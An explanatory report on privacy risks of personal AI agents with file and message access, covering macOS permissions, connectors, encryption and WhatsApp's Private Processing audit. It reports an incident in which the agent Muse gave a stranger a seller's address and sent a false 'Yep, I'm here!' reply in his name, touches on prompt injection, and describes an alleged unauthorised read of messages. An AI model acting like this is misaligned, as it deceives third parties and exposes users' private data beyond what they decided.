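# Personal AI agents with access to files and messages: privacy risks and controls

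## What is a personal AI agent, and how does it reach files and messages?

A personal AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a person's data and act for them. Winnipeg Free Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can help word a reply to a colleague, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive the colleague's message, work out what the user would want to say and send the answer.

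Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. OpenAI followed the same month with dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user links. The ChatGPT app for Mac and Anthropic's Claude Cowork can work with the files on a person's own computer. The privacy problem comes from combining access to someone's mail, chats and documents with the ability to send information. Software that can do both may pass private information to the wrong person, either by mistake or because an outsider has tricked it.

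Millions of people now use such agents. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer use it regularly. Just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal Meta data from about the start of October in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of US users were still using Muse after seven days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026).

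Newer figures are higher. 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), a Chinese market report, cites Sensor Tower figures showing about 510,000 Muse downloads a day over the thirty days to early December, up from 260,000 in the first month, and seven-day retention of 45% on 4 December. The 700 million in its headline is Morgan Stanley's estimate of how many people are online in the eight countries where Muse is available, not how many use it. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened dots on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month. Personal accounts had previously needed a $100 plan. Dots became available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland at the same time.

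### How an agent works

Without tools, a model can only write text. Every agent runs its model in a loop that lets it use tools. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the user's new request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search of a mailbox for messages from a certain person. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic documents the same cycle for Claude, where a quick question may take two or three passes and a complex job dozens of tool calls.

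The loop matters for privacy partly because whatever the agent reads stays in the prompt. An email it opened early on is still there when the model later writes to somebody else. The email is also in the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that models do not reliably tell the two apart. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent takes text as an instruction although the user did not intend it as one.

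An agent can also lose instructions during a long job. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so as the conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request. If a user begins a long session with "don't give anyone my home address", the model may no longer have that instruction an hour later.

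When an agent reads a file on a laptop, the loop adds the file's text to the next prompt and sends it to wherever the model runs. For the large commercial models, that is a company's servers. In the design that Bolin describes, the harness resends the whole conversation so far with each query. A user can set that harness to use a different model, in principle one on the same laptop, and then the text need not leave the machine.

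Syed and colleagues define an agentic system as one that splits a goal into sub-tasks, acts, observes the results and repeats, with human oversight "at a frequency substantially lower than the action frequency".

### Four routes to personal data

**Files on the computer.** The oldest way to reach files is through the operating system. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* distinguishes three layers of control on a Mac. File permissions determine which user accounts may read or change each file. A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks a program can reach. On macOS, the app's developer sets these limits and the user cannot change them, but many apps do not run in a sandbox. Privacy protection, which people see as pop-up requests, requires an app to get the user's consent before it can access places such as the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud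 storage and backups.

A user can give that consent folder by folder or all at once. The macOS permission that grants it all at once, Full Disk Access, lets an app read nearly all of a user's files. According to Apple's *App privacy access settings*, these include Time Machine backups and data belonging to Mail, Messages and Safari. An agent with this permission can search years of conversations without opening the Messages app. It can also change or delete files wherever the ordinary file permissions allow, though file access alone does not let it send a message from the user's account. The agent reads the files on the Mac, and the model then processes the text wherever the model runs.

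macOS applies the privacy settings of the app responsible for a process. When a user starts an agent from the command line in Terminal, that app is Terminal, so the agent has whatever access the user gave Terminal, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose.

**The screen and other apps.** An agent can also use the computer much as its owner does, by looking at the screen and clicking. Apple lists separate permissions for this. Accessibility lets an app run scripts and system commands to control the Mac, Automation lets it control other apps, and further settings cover recording the screen and monitoring what the user types. Screen readers and voice-control tools need Accessibility, but the same permission lets an agent use any app the person uses, including apps that weren't designed for agents.

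A single switch in macOS 27.2 gives an app broad control of the device and access to its data. According to Apple's description, reproduced in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), the app can then view and send email, edit contacts, record the screen and "control any app on your Mac", among other things. Version 27.3 lets users name the apps instead. Here too, the clicks happen on the Mac, but the contents of the screen are sent to the model.

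Some agents use websites through a computer that isn't the user's. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse has its own browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and can fill in forms there after the person has closed the app. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites with logins from a password manager. An agent that has the password may be able to use a website even if the site offers no official link to agents.

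**Connectors to online accounts.** A connector lets an agent read from or act in an outside account or app, such as a mailbox or a messaging app. The person signs in to the service once and approves a set of permissions. The agent's servers and the service's servers then exchange data directly, even when the person's device is off.

Claude inherits the person's permissions in the connected service, and Anthropic says the connector cannot reach a file that the person cannot open. For most people that is a loose limit, since they can open everything in their own mailbox. OpenAI separates the controls further. The outside provider's authorisation determines which account and permissions ChatGPT has, action controls determine what it can do with them, and a third setting determines when it must ask first. The third setting ranges from "always ask" to allowing all actions. OpenAI notes that this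 setting gives an app no new access, and choosing "always ask" does not reduce the access already granted.

That grant can be hard to narrow. When a user connects Google apps to ChatGPT, OpenAI requires them to approve every permission requested; if they leave one out, they get an error message and are asked to select them all. Other products separate permission to read from permission to write. Muse users choose whether the agent may only read their mail or also send it, and Anthropic lets an organisation allow Claude to search and summarise email but block it from sending any. The actions that agents can take with write access have been growing. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* describes a Gmail connector that can send messages and a Drive connector that can share, move and trash files.

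Companies handle the retrieved data differently. Anthropic stores what its Google connectors retrieve on its own servers, and says that Claude fetches data only when the user's request calls for it. OpenAI says that an ordinary connection creates no synced index of the account, but that with the Memory feature on, ChatGPT may use some of what it reads to personalise later answers. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, eligible users can also set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message or Slack channel message arrives, which means a stranger can trigger such a task by sending an email.

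**The agent as a contact.** The newest arrangement puts the agent inside the conversation. People can message Muse in WhatsApp as they would a friend. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user can copy one in on a thread. Such an agent reads messages sent to it or posted in groups and threads that include it, and it can reply to everyone there. The processing happens on its maker's servers. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipients' devices read a message, which keeps it from the service carrying it. It does not keep the message from an agent that is one of the recipients.

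In a group, the agent may also have access to more information than the people asking it. Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail* covers Claude Tag, a version of Claude for shared work channels that was still in beta. The connector lets Claude read documents, calendar events and email in the channel, and Claude connects "with its own credential, not a person's". What a member can learn by asking therefore depends on what that credential can open.

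### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user waiting for a car types "find the address Ana sent me and tell the driver". Nothing about this request is sensitive or unusual. An agent with access to the relevant apps might take the following steps.

1. It reads the contacts to find out who Ana is. There are two, and the search returns phone numbers and email addresses for both.
2. It reads the message history, since the request doesn't say where the address is. The search brings back a stretch of conversation with the right Ana: the address, the code for her front door, and some remarks about her health.
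3. It reads the mailbox as well, because an older email from Ana contains a different address.
4. It reads the calendar to settle which of the two is meant, and finds dinner at Ana's tonight among the day's other appointments.
5. It reads the ride booking to identify the driver and find a way to reach them.
6. It writes to the driver. This is the only step that anyone else sees, and depending on the settings the agent may ask for approval first.
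7. It may write once more, to its own records: the conversation history and perhaps a remembered note of where Ana lives.

The model read five sources to write the one line of text the driver needed. When it wrote the message, its context included the door code and the health remarks as well as the address. Some drivers need a door code, and the user didn't specify whether to include it, so the model has to judge.

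The routes differ in how much of this they allow an agent to do. With Full Disk Access, an agent could find the address in the Mac's stored messages but couldn't tell the driver. With control of the screen, it could do both by opening each app in turn. With connectors, it could do both only if the service Ana used and the ride company each have one. An agent that is only a contact in a chat app would have to wait for the user to forward Ana's message, so it can do the least of the four but also has access to the least information.

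### Permissions made for one app at a time

Phone and computer permissions developed around apps with a known purpose. The first time an app tries to use the camera or another app's information, the user sees a request with an explanation. In Apple's examples, a social networking app requests access to photos, and a messaging app requests access to contacts to find friends who also use it. The developer knows in advance what access the app needs, and the user can judge whether the request makes sense.

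The access an agent needs depends on what the user asks for next. Its maker can have it request permission at each step, which in Ana's case could mean five requests before the car arrives, or request all access at the start. Asking once is more convenient. The Eclectic Light Company observes that even for ordinary software, adding an app to the Full Disk Access list is usually the simplest way to fix access problems, and that this can give many apps access to private data they don't need.

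A deeper problem is that the permission controls whether an app may read messages, but not where their contents may go next. That was tolerable when the app reading the contacts was a messaging app with one obvious use for them. With an agent, each permission in the example above could be reasonable on its own and Ana's door code could still end up with a stranger, because the harm comes from combining permissions.

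macOS also relies on signs of what the user intends. When a person picks a folder in a save window, the system takes the choice as permission to write there. An agent that picks the folder itself gives no such sign, so the system has to fall back on a standing grant made earlier, for tasks nobody had yet thought of.

The cautious response is to withhold access. In October 2026, CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* interviewed the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz, who would love the help but does not trust the available agents with email, bank details or health records. Withholding access is defensible, but it makes an agent much less useful because one that can't read mail and messages cannot find Ana's address.

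## Does end-to-end encryption still protect a message that an agent can read?

End-to-end encryption still protects a message as it travels between devices, but it does not protect the copy that is decrypted on the recipient's device for them to read. An agent with access to that device can read the decrypted text, and if the agent's model runs on a company's servers, the text is sent there too. A message sent through an encrypted app can therefore reach a third party without anyone breaking the encryption.

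### Whittaker and Tiwari's argument

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari argued in *AI Agent, AI Spy* that agents threaten the privacy of every app on a device, no matter how well developers built the app. They gave the talk in December 2025 at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany.

Tiwari and Whittaker point out that Signal's developers can encrypt messages and keep as little data as possible, but the app still depends on the operating system it runs on, whether Windows, macOS, iOS or Android. They say operating systems and browsers used to be largely neutral. They managed the machine's resources and enforced the user's choices, and a secure app could treat them as a stable foundation. In their talk, Tiwari and Whittaker compare the separation between such an app and the rest of the device to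 the blood-brain barrier.

Agents built into the system remove that separation. Tiwari and Whittaker's main example is Microsoft's Recall, which keeps a "photographic memory" of what a person does on a Windows computer. They also name Google's Magic Cue and OpenAI's Atlas browser. Encryption, however strong, can't protect a message from software that captures it before the sender's app encrypts it or after the recipient's app decrypts it. Setting a Signal message to disappear after a day doesn't help either, because Signal has no control over the captured copy.

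A thief who wants someone's messages, bank details and health records would normally have to get into several apps, each with its own defences. An agent that can read all of those apps, or a record of everything that appeared on the screen, puts this information in one place. Tiwari and Whittaker call this "a catastrophic single point of failure".

Tiwari and Whittaker are right about decrypted text, but they overstate their conclusion when they write that surveillance by the operating system makes end-to-end encryption "effectively useless". Encryption still prevents a government tapping a cable or a dishonest employee of the messaging company from reading messages. To read them through an agent, an outsider has to get into a particular person's device or agent account, which is much harder to do to everyone at once. The agent's maker is the exception, since it may receive text from millions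 of users.

How much protection end-to-end encryption still gives depends on the agent's design. Recall records continuously, so it holds messages that nobody asked it to find. An agent that opens a conversation only on request exposes less. One whose model runs on the device need not send the text to any company, but most agents are not built that way. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family* reports Whittaker's objection that an agent connected to a cloud provider typically has to be able to read a person's data to process it.

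Tiwari and Whittaker propose emergency measures, which they call a "tourniquet". Operating systems should let developers mark an app as sensitive, which would block agents from it by default. Users should be able to allow or refuse agents app by app. Companies should explain in plain language what data they access and how they use it, and researchers who look for weaknesses need encouragement and protection. The last point has some precedent, since they credit "technically-grounded collective outrage" with making Microsoft redesign Recall (Tiwari and Whittaker, 2025).

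### ChatGPT in Apple Messages

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search, draft and send messages through Apple's Messages app. It covers iMessage, which is Apple's encrypted service, SMS, and RCS, a newer standard for messages between Apple and Android phones. MacRumors (2026) lists OpenAI's suggested requests, which include finding birthdays in past messages and adding them to the calendar, or offering a friend a few free evenings for dinner. The plugin can also go through the message archive and summarise whom a person talks to and what they talk about.

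OpenAI's Messages plugin for ChatGPT needs Full Disk Access, access to contact names, Accessibility permission, and permission to control the Mac through AppleScript, Apple's scripting language. OpenAI told the reporter Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, that the plugin relies on these existing macOS features and that Apple built no new interface for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* explains that this is possible because the Messages database is on the Mac's disk. Full Disk Access gives the plugin far more access than it needs for a task such as finding a birthday.

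As OpenAI describes it, the plugin differs from Recall in that it is off until the user installs it and grants the permissions, does not index the message history, and reads messages only when a request calls for them. For example, if the user asks for a summary of a conversation with one contact, the plugin reads that thread. The desktop app also stores ChatGPT conversations on the Mac by default, including any message text they contain. Sataua reports that if the user chooses cloud storage instead, that text may stay on OpenAI's servers until the user deletes it, and may inform ChatGPT's memories about the user.

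"Local" here describes where the plugin runs and where the app stores the conversation, not where the model runs. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which had to correct its first explanation of this, tells readers that OpenAI processes their conversation when they use ChatGPT. That is consistent with how cloud-based agents work. Yet the law firm Holland & Hart, in *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, understood OpenAI to mean that the plugin both processes and stores message content locally by default. The Next Web complained that the release notes did not specify which parts of a conversation leave the Mac.

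It is safest to assume that any message ChatGPT reads to answer a request passes through OpenAI's servers, even if OpenAI does not save it there. For most people, this is a modest exposure of one thread at a time. A request such as "who have I lost touch with?" exposes more because ChatGPT has to read many messages to answer it.

### Can the plugin send messages without approval?

By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve each message and its recipients. Within a day or so of the launch, some outlets claimed that it could text people without asking.

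The claim seems to come from a known issue in OpenAI's guide. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports the guide's warning that Messages may be unable to show the confirmation needed to send when a task is set to "Full access" or approval prompts are otherwise off. OpenAI suggests turning the prompts back on. The warning appears to describe a message that goes unsent because the user never sees the confirmation.

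The Next Web, describing the same issue, wrote that certain tasks can "disable the approval prompt" and called this a failure of the safety mechanism. PhoneArena, which cites The Next Web on another point, went further and wrote that such tasks can get around the prompt and send messages without the user's permission. *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), an entry dated 21 August in the OECD's incident monitor, then presented such a security flaw as established fact. The monitor labels that text as AI-generated and warns against reporting it as the OECD's official view. None of the three describes a message that was actually sent without approval.

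The guide is the closest OpenAI has come to an answer, and it suggests a bug that blocks sending. Its description isn't a test and can't rule out other faults, but the published evidence for unapproved sending consists of accounts that repeat earlier accounts.

Users can, however, choose to give up the approval step. When ChatGPT asks to send something, the user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat". The second option skips every later approval for that conversation until the user removes the chat from a list in the settings. OpenAI warns that this removes the last review before a message goes out. A user in a busy family group can easily choose this option and then forget it is on.

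### Spyware, screenshots and the people who never agreed

Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Fortune that the plugin was "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compared it to spyware. Walsh accepts that the mathematics of the encryption is intact. But he argues that people choose an encrypted app to keep third parties out of a conversation, and that this purpose has failed once other software can read the messages on one person's Mac. He also worries about a "side door" for hackers, insiders and governments. Police who can't get a conversation from Apple might ask another company for its copy, if one exists.

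Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, called the word spyware "a little too strong". Spyware typically takes information without the user's permission, while this feature is off by default and requires the user to grant access. But Richardson told Sataua that it still brings "significant risk" to a channel people have considered secure, and that users who give OpenAI or Anthropic access to their messages lose many of the benefits of end-to-end encryption. Lookout has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against this kind of risk, but Richardson's account of what encryption covers is standard.

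Richardson and Walsh disagree less than it seems, because they are thinking of different people. Richardson is thinking of the person who installs the plugin and has agreed to its use. Walsh is thinking of everyone that person talks to, who haven't agreed and won't be notified. A friend who wants to know whether an agent reads her messages can't find out from the Messages app, so she has to ask each person she writes to.

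Calling the plugin spyware is also unhelpful because it suggests that the user is a victim, when the user is the one sharing. In its advice to journalists and their sources, Freedom of the Press Foundation argues that a contact could just as easily take screenshots and store them with any cloud provider, and that the same is true on Signal. On this view, AI amplifies the old risk that the other person won't respect one's privacy.

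An agent changes how a recipient shares messages. Someone who takes a screenshot chooses a message, knows what it contains and can consider whether the sender would mind. Someone who asks an agent to "find the address Ana sent me" makes no such decision about the rest of the thread, so the agent may read Ana's remarks about her health without the user having thought of them. Because the user hasn't betrayed Ana in any ordinary sense, people are less likely to feel they need to tell her.

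A person would need weeks to read ten years of messages and work out who is ill, who is short of money and who has fallen out with whom. An agent can search and summarise the same archive quickly, and its standing permission also covers future messages. A screenshot can still do more damage in a particular case, since someone can post it publicly in seconds, but the agent is the greater concern for the many messages that nobody would have bothered to copy.

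Group chats make the consent problem worse, because one participant with the plugin exposes everybody's messages. Suppose 5% of people use such a tool, independently of one another. A message to one person then has a 5% chance of reaching a user. In a group with ten other members, the chance that at least one is a user is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with twenty others it is about 64%. The 5% is invented for illustration, and real groups would vary because friends and colleagues often adopt the same tools. But someone in several large groups can't reasonably assume that no agent can read any of them.

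The plugin is a particular problem for people with a professional duty of secrecy, and Holland & Hart advised lawyers to consider what it means for confidentiality. A lawyer can keep agents off her own devices, but her messages are also on her clients' devices. Workplaces have a similar problem because the message archive on a managed Mac may mix personal and professional correspondence, though administrators can at least disable the plugin on those Macs.

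ChatGPT is part of a wider pattern. Lookout told Fortune that it had analyzed more than 420 million Android and iOS apps and found that AI apps had gained permissions and capabilities over the past year.

### Processing on the device

If people use agents with their messages anyway, the next best protection is to stop the agent's maker from seeing the text. The most direct way is to run the model on the user's own machine, so the user doesn't have to trust a company's promise about what happens on its servers.

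Capable models are hard to run on personal devices because they are large. Meta has released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can download and run themselves, and NVIDIA promotes it for agents that process data locally on desktops and workstations. At 16 bits per parameter, its parameters alone take up about 60 gigabytes of memory. Compressing them to 4 bits each reduces that to about 15 gigabytes, which suits a good laptop but is more than the total memory of most phones. The most capable commercial models remain on company servers.

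Running the model locally protects messages only from the model's provider. An agent on a laptop can still send a message to the wrong person, and if it searches the web, the query leaves the machine. The sender still won't know that software has read the message.

Many products will therefore process some requests on the device and others on a server. Freedom of the Press Foundation suggested in August that readers who wanted help with their messages could wait for Apple's new Siri. Apple planned to process simpler requests on the device and send more complex ones to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that it could not see the requests.

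### Protected hardware: WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta has built servers with a similar aim for WhatsApp. The system, called Private Processing and announced in April 2025, is designed to let people use AI on encrypted chats, for example to summarise unread messages (Meta, 2025). It relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area where a server can process data while hiding it from the machine's operator. The AI features are optional, and WhatsApp has a setting for keeping a sensitive chat out of them.

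Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes how a request travels.

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential. This proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose it is.
2. The phone connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta.
3. A load balancer that doesn't know who the user is picks a protected server. This makes it hard for an attacker to steer one chosen person's messages to a compromised machine.
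4. The server sends an attestation, which is a report, signed by the processor, that identifies the software it has loaded. The phone checks this against a log that an outside company keeps, currently Cloudflare, and sends nothing if the check fails.
5. The phone encrypts the messages with a temporary key that only the phone and the protected server have. The server produces the summary, sends it back and keeps no access to the messages.

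Most of the security depends on the fourth step. The phone checks which software is running before it sends anything, and outside researchers can examine that software, so users don't have to rely solely on the company's description of it, as they would with an ordinary cloud service. If Meta swapped in a version that copied messages, the attestation would change and the phone would refuse to connect. This protection is much stronger than a privacy policy, provided that the attestation is accurate.

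The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Inference before its launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The four it describes in detail all allowed the phone to accept an attestation from a system that was no longer trustworthy.

In one case, the server loaded some configuration files after the hardware had recorded which software was running. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to add code that logged every message, and the attestation would still have passed. In another, the hardware's record left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is attached, so an attacker who controlled the host machine could have invented a device with access to the protected memory and read messages or encryption keys from that memory.

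One of the other two was that the phone relied on the processor firmware to report how recent its own security patches were, so an old version with known holes could pass for a current one. The other was that nothing tied an attestation to a particular connection, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them to run a convincing fake indefinitely.

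Meta fixed these four problems. It now restricts what the configuration files can contain, verifies the hardware tables at start-up, checks the patch level against a certificate signed by the chipmaker AMD, and ties each attestation to a single connection. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated low severity or informational, and gave a reason for each.

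The audit is partly reassuring because it found flaws in how Meta had built the system, but no fundamental flaw in the idea of protected hardware. Meta also let outsiders examine the system before it handled anyone's messages, and published the results. But a large company with every reason to get this right still made eight serious design mistakes, some of which would have given its own staff access. Trail of Bits expects other companies to repeat the same subtle mistakes. Users don't yet have much reason to rely on a company's trusted execution environment if it hasn't been independently audited.

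### What the hardware cannot prevent

Protected hardware moves trust from the company running the service to the companies making the chips. Meta uses processors from AMD and NVIDIA, and its defences don't cover attacks that need those vendors' help. AMD's defences exclude certain side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as patterns of memory use. System designers have to guard against those attacks by other means.

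Physical access is another weak point. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have recently published attacks on both AMD's and Intel's versions of the technology. The NVIDIA chips that Meta uses do not encrypt the graphics processor's memory, or the link between processors when a model needs more than one. Meta argues that this data is hard to intercept because the connections are fast and there is no commercial equipment for tapping them. That is a reasonable defence against a rogue technician, but a weaker one against a government with money and access to the building.

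Outside researchers can confirm that the published software does what Meta claims only if they can rebuild it and get an identical result. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on this but that full reproducibility was still difficult.

There is a different kind of gap when the model needs outside information, such as news or a football score. The model writes a search query based on the user's prompt and the relevant conversation, and the server sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search engine. Meta strips the user's identity from each query, limits it to 100 characters and allows at most five queries per prompt. Users can see the queries and can turn web search off.

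These limits are sensible, but five queries of 100 characters can still leak 500 characters, and a door code or a diagnosis needs far fewer. Meta's paper states that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, so prompt injection cannot expose anything to outsiders, yet it also gives prompt injection as one reason for capping the number of searches. The claim may hold for a feature that only summarises messages, but it is too strong for one that can also search the web.

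Summarising a chat is an easy case for this approach because the summary goes back to the person who asked for it. A personal agent that sends email, books taxis and fills in forms has to share information with others all the time. Protected hardware can show that the right software is running, but not that the model chose the right information to give a taxi driver.

### Muse and the company that runs it

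Muse doesn't yet have this protection. Its virtual machine, which Meta (2026) calls Muse Secure VM, also stores the person's data and the credentials for connected services. The machine is isolated from other people's agents. Meta says it does not share the person's conversations or the data in the machine with its advertising systems.

The isolation is not designed to keep Meta out. SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta's AI division, told Wired that company policy forbids looking inside a user's machine but that Meta technically could. A policy can stop a curious employee from looking, especially if the company enforces it, but it does little against an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. Meta can also change the policy at any time. Because Meta has technical access, it could hand over a user's data if a court ordered it to.

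Some data also leaves the machine in normal use. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse sends out "limited data" for inference (running the model) and telemetry (technical reports that let engineers monitor the system). For an agent that reads mail, the data needed for inference includes the mail.

Muse's default setting also allows Meta to train its models on what people say to the agent (Fried, 2026, *Meta's new motto*), though they can opt out. So a person who connects a mailbox and doesn't change the setting lets Meta learn from their interactions with the agent, and their correspondents have no part in that choice. Meta plans to earn money from Muse by taking a small fee on transactions, which gives it less reason to mine the data for advertising than it has with its older products, but that could change if the fees disappoint.

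In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people should have a fully private mode for personal agents, in which neither Meta nor any other service provider could see their information. Meta's planned product, Muse Confidential VM, would run each user's virtual machine in a trusted execution environment and encrypt its contents, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds.

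At the launch in September, Meta aimed to release this option before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). On 25 September, Fried still described it as "soon-to-be-available". Whether Meta has released it since is unconfirmed. Until users switch to it, they are relying on Meta's promise not to look at their data.

Much will depend on details that the announcement leaves open. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, so the protected machine must be able to use the decrypted data while the user is away. If the Confidential VM sends text to ordinary servers for inference, as the current version may, encrypting the machine would not keep Meta from seeing that text. Meta would have to run the model in protected hardware too, as it already does for WhatsApp. An outside audit before release would be very valuable, given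 what the WhatsApp audit found.

Even a Confidential VM that worked perfectly would keep out only Meta. Gmail would still hold the user's mail, and the agent inside the VM could still read all of it and write to anyone the user had allowed. Muse could include Ana's health remarks in its message to the driver even if the encryption worked as designed.

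## How do agents expose private information when nobody is attacking them?

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let the AI agent Muse handle the sale. Muse accepted a stranger's offer, gave him Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. Within a day of the listing, the man turned up outside the house late at night, and Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the arrangement. Associated Press' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) covered the case in October, and Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026) reports that Robb and the buyer later made amends.

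The buyer made an offer and asked for the address, as any buyer might, and nobody tricked Muse. Either Muse had permissions that Robb never meant to give it, or it used reasonable permissions badly. While Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. Sataua's later report doesn't list exactly what Robb had allowed.

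Robb had put Muse in charge of his keyboard listing. Muse could reply to buyers from his account and had his address, which is roughly the access that selling a keyboard requires. But it lacked the judgement to tell Robb before a stranger came to his door. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list" and says the risk depends on which keys. The comparison describes the permissions well, but a friend with the same keys and list would have phoned Robb first, and an agent with permission to reply to buyers won't necessarily do so.

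### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 law review article, helps explain what Muse got wrong. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information. *Say Something Else* (2026) contrasts this with the idea that privacy means secrecy or control. A person might happily tell a close friend something that would be risky to tell a manager.

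The theory of contextual integrity describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it flows. As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) summarises it, a flow respects contextual integrity only when all five fit the norms of the setting.

In Robb's case, most of the five look fairly normal for Marketplace. The subject was Robb himself. The type of information was a home address, which *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) describes as the seller's pickup address, and sellers often give those out. The recipient was a stranger, as most buyers are. The sender is less straightforward, because Muse wrote from Robb's account and the buyer may well have thought he was talking to Robb.

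The clearest violation is of the terms on which sellers share their addresses. A seller normally gives out an address after deciding that a particular buyer may come at a particular time, and then expects the visit. Muse gave out the address without the seller having made that decision.

Contextual integrity is less useful for judging "Yep, I'm here!", because the message was false and so did not reveal where Robb was. The harm was that Muse misled someone in his name. An honest reply would have caused a privacy problem by telling a stranger that Robb was out.

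A filter that blocked every home address would have protected Robb, but it would also have prevented any pickup from his door. An agent needs to know the norms for when sharing information is appropriate. Some computer scientists have translated norms from legislation into formal logic, while others have surveyed people about what they consider appropriate. Neither method is likely to produce a rule for every keyboard sale, so an agent has to infer most norms from the situation and from what its user has told it.

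### The dispute over Muse and Apple Messages

Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, wrote in September that Meta's Muse had cited a private Apple Messages thread that he had never given it permission to read. Meta replied that Muse can read messages only if the user has both granted Full Disk Access and turned on a Messages connector. The Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle said that Full Disk Access alone makes message files readable.

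Meta and Wardle can both be right, because Meta was describing how its product is supposed to behave and Wardle what macOS allows. macOS checks whether the app has Full Disk Access, but not the connector setting inside Meta's software. If a user grants Full Disk Access and leaves the connector off, only Meta's own code keeps Muse out of the message archive. Someone who granted the permission so that an agent could find a tax form may not realise this.

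Aten's account is therefore technically possible if Muse had Full Disk Access, even if Meta described its rule accurately. A bug could have bypassed the connector setting, or a general search of the disk could have found the message database. But Wardle's point about what an app could read doesn't show what Muse did read. The public statements don't establish which permissions were active on Aten's Mac at the time, whether the connector was on, or whether the text came from the database. An agent that can see the screen could have read a message there. A record of the files Muse opened and the Mac's permission settings that day would probably settle this.

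Some coverage has gone beyond this evidence. In *Apple changes Full Disk Access permission in macOS*, Holwerda (2026) writes that Muse was apparently reading people's private messages and sending messages without informing them, but the only source he links for this is Aten's column. He also says the story prompted Apple to announce tighter controls on Full Disk Access.

Aten found out because Muse mentioned the thread. If Muse had read the same messages without mentioning them, Aten would have had little reason to look.

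### Memory carries facts from one setting to another

Agents can also expose information long after their users willingly shared it, because many assistants now keep a long-term memory. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) describes systems that summarise past conversations, extract facts and relationships, or retrieve old exchanges that seem relevant to the current request. ChatGPT combines explicitly saved facts with references to earlier conversations, and builds a profile of the user over time.

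*PersistBench* (2026) examines a setup in which the harness adds memories from earlier conversations to the standing instructions at the start of each new one. Suppose someone asks an agent for help finding a divorce lawyer in March, then asks it to write to a prospective landlord in June. The divorce may be in the prompt again, although the person didn't mention it in June, and the model has to work out that it doesn't belong in the letter.

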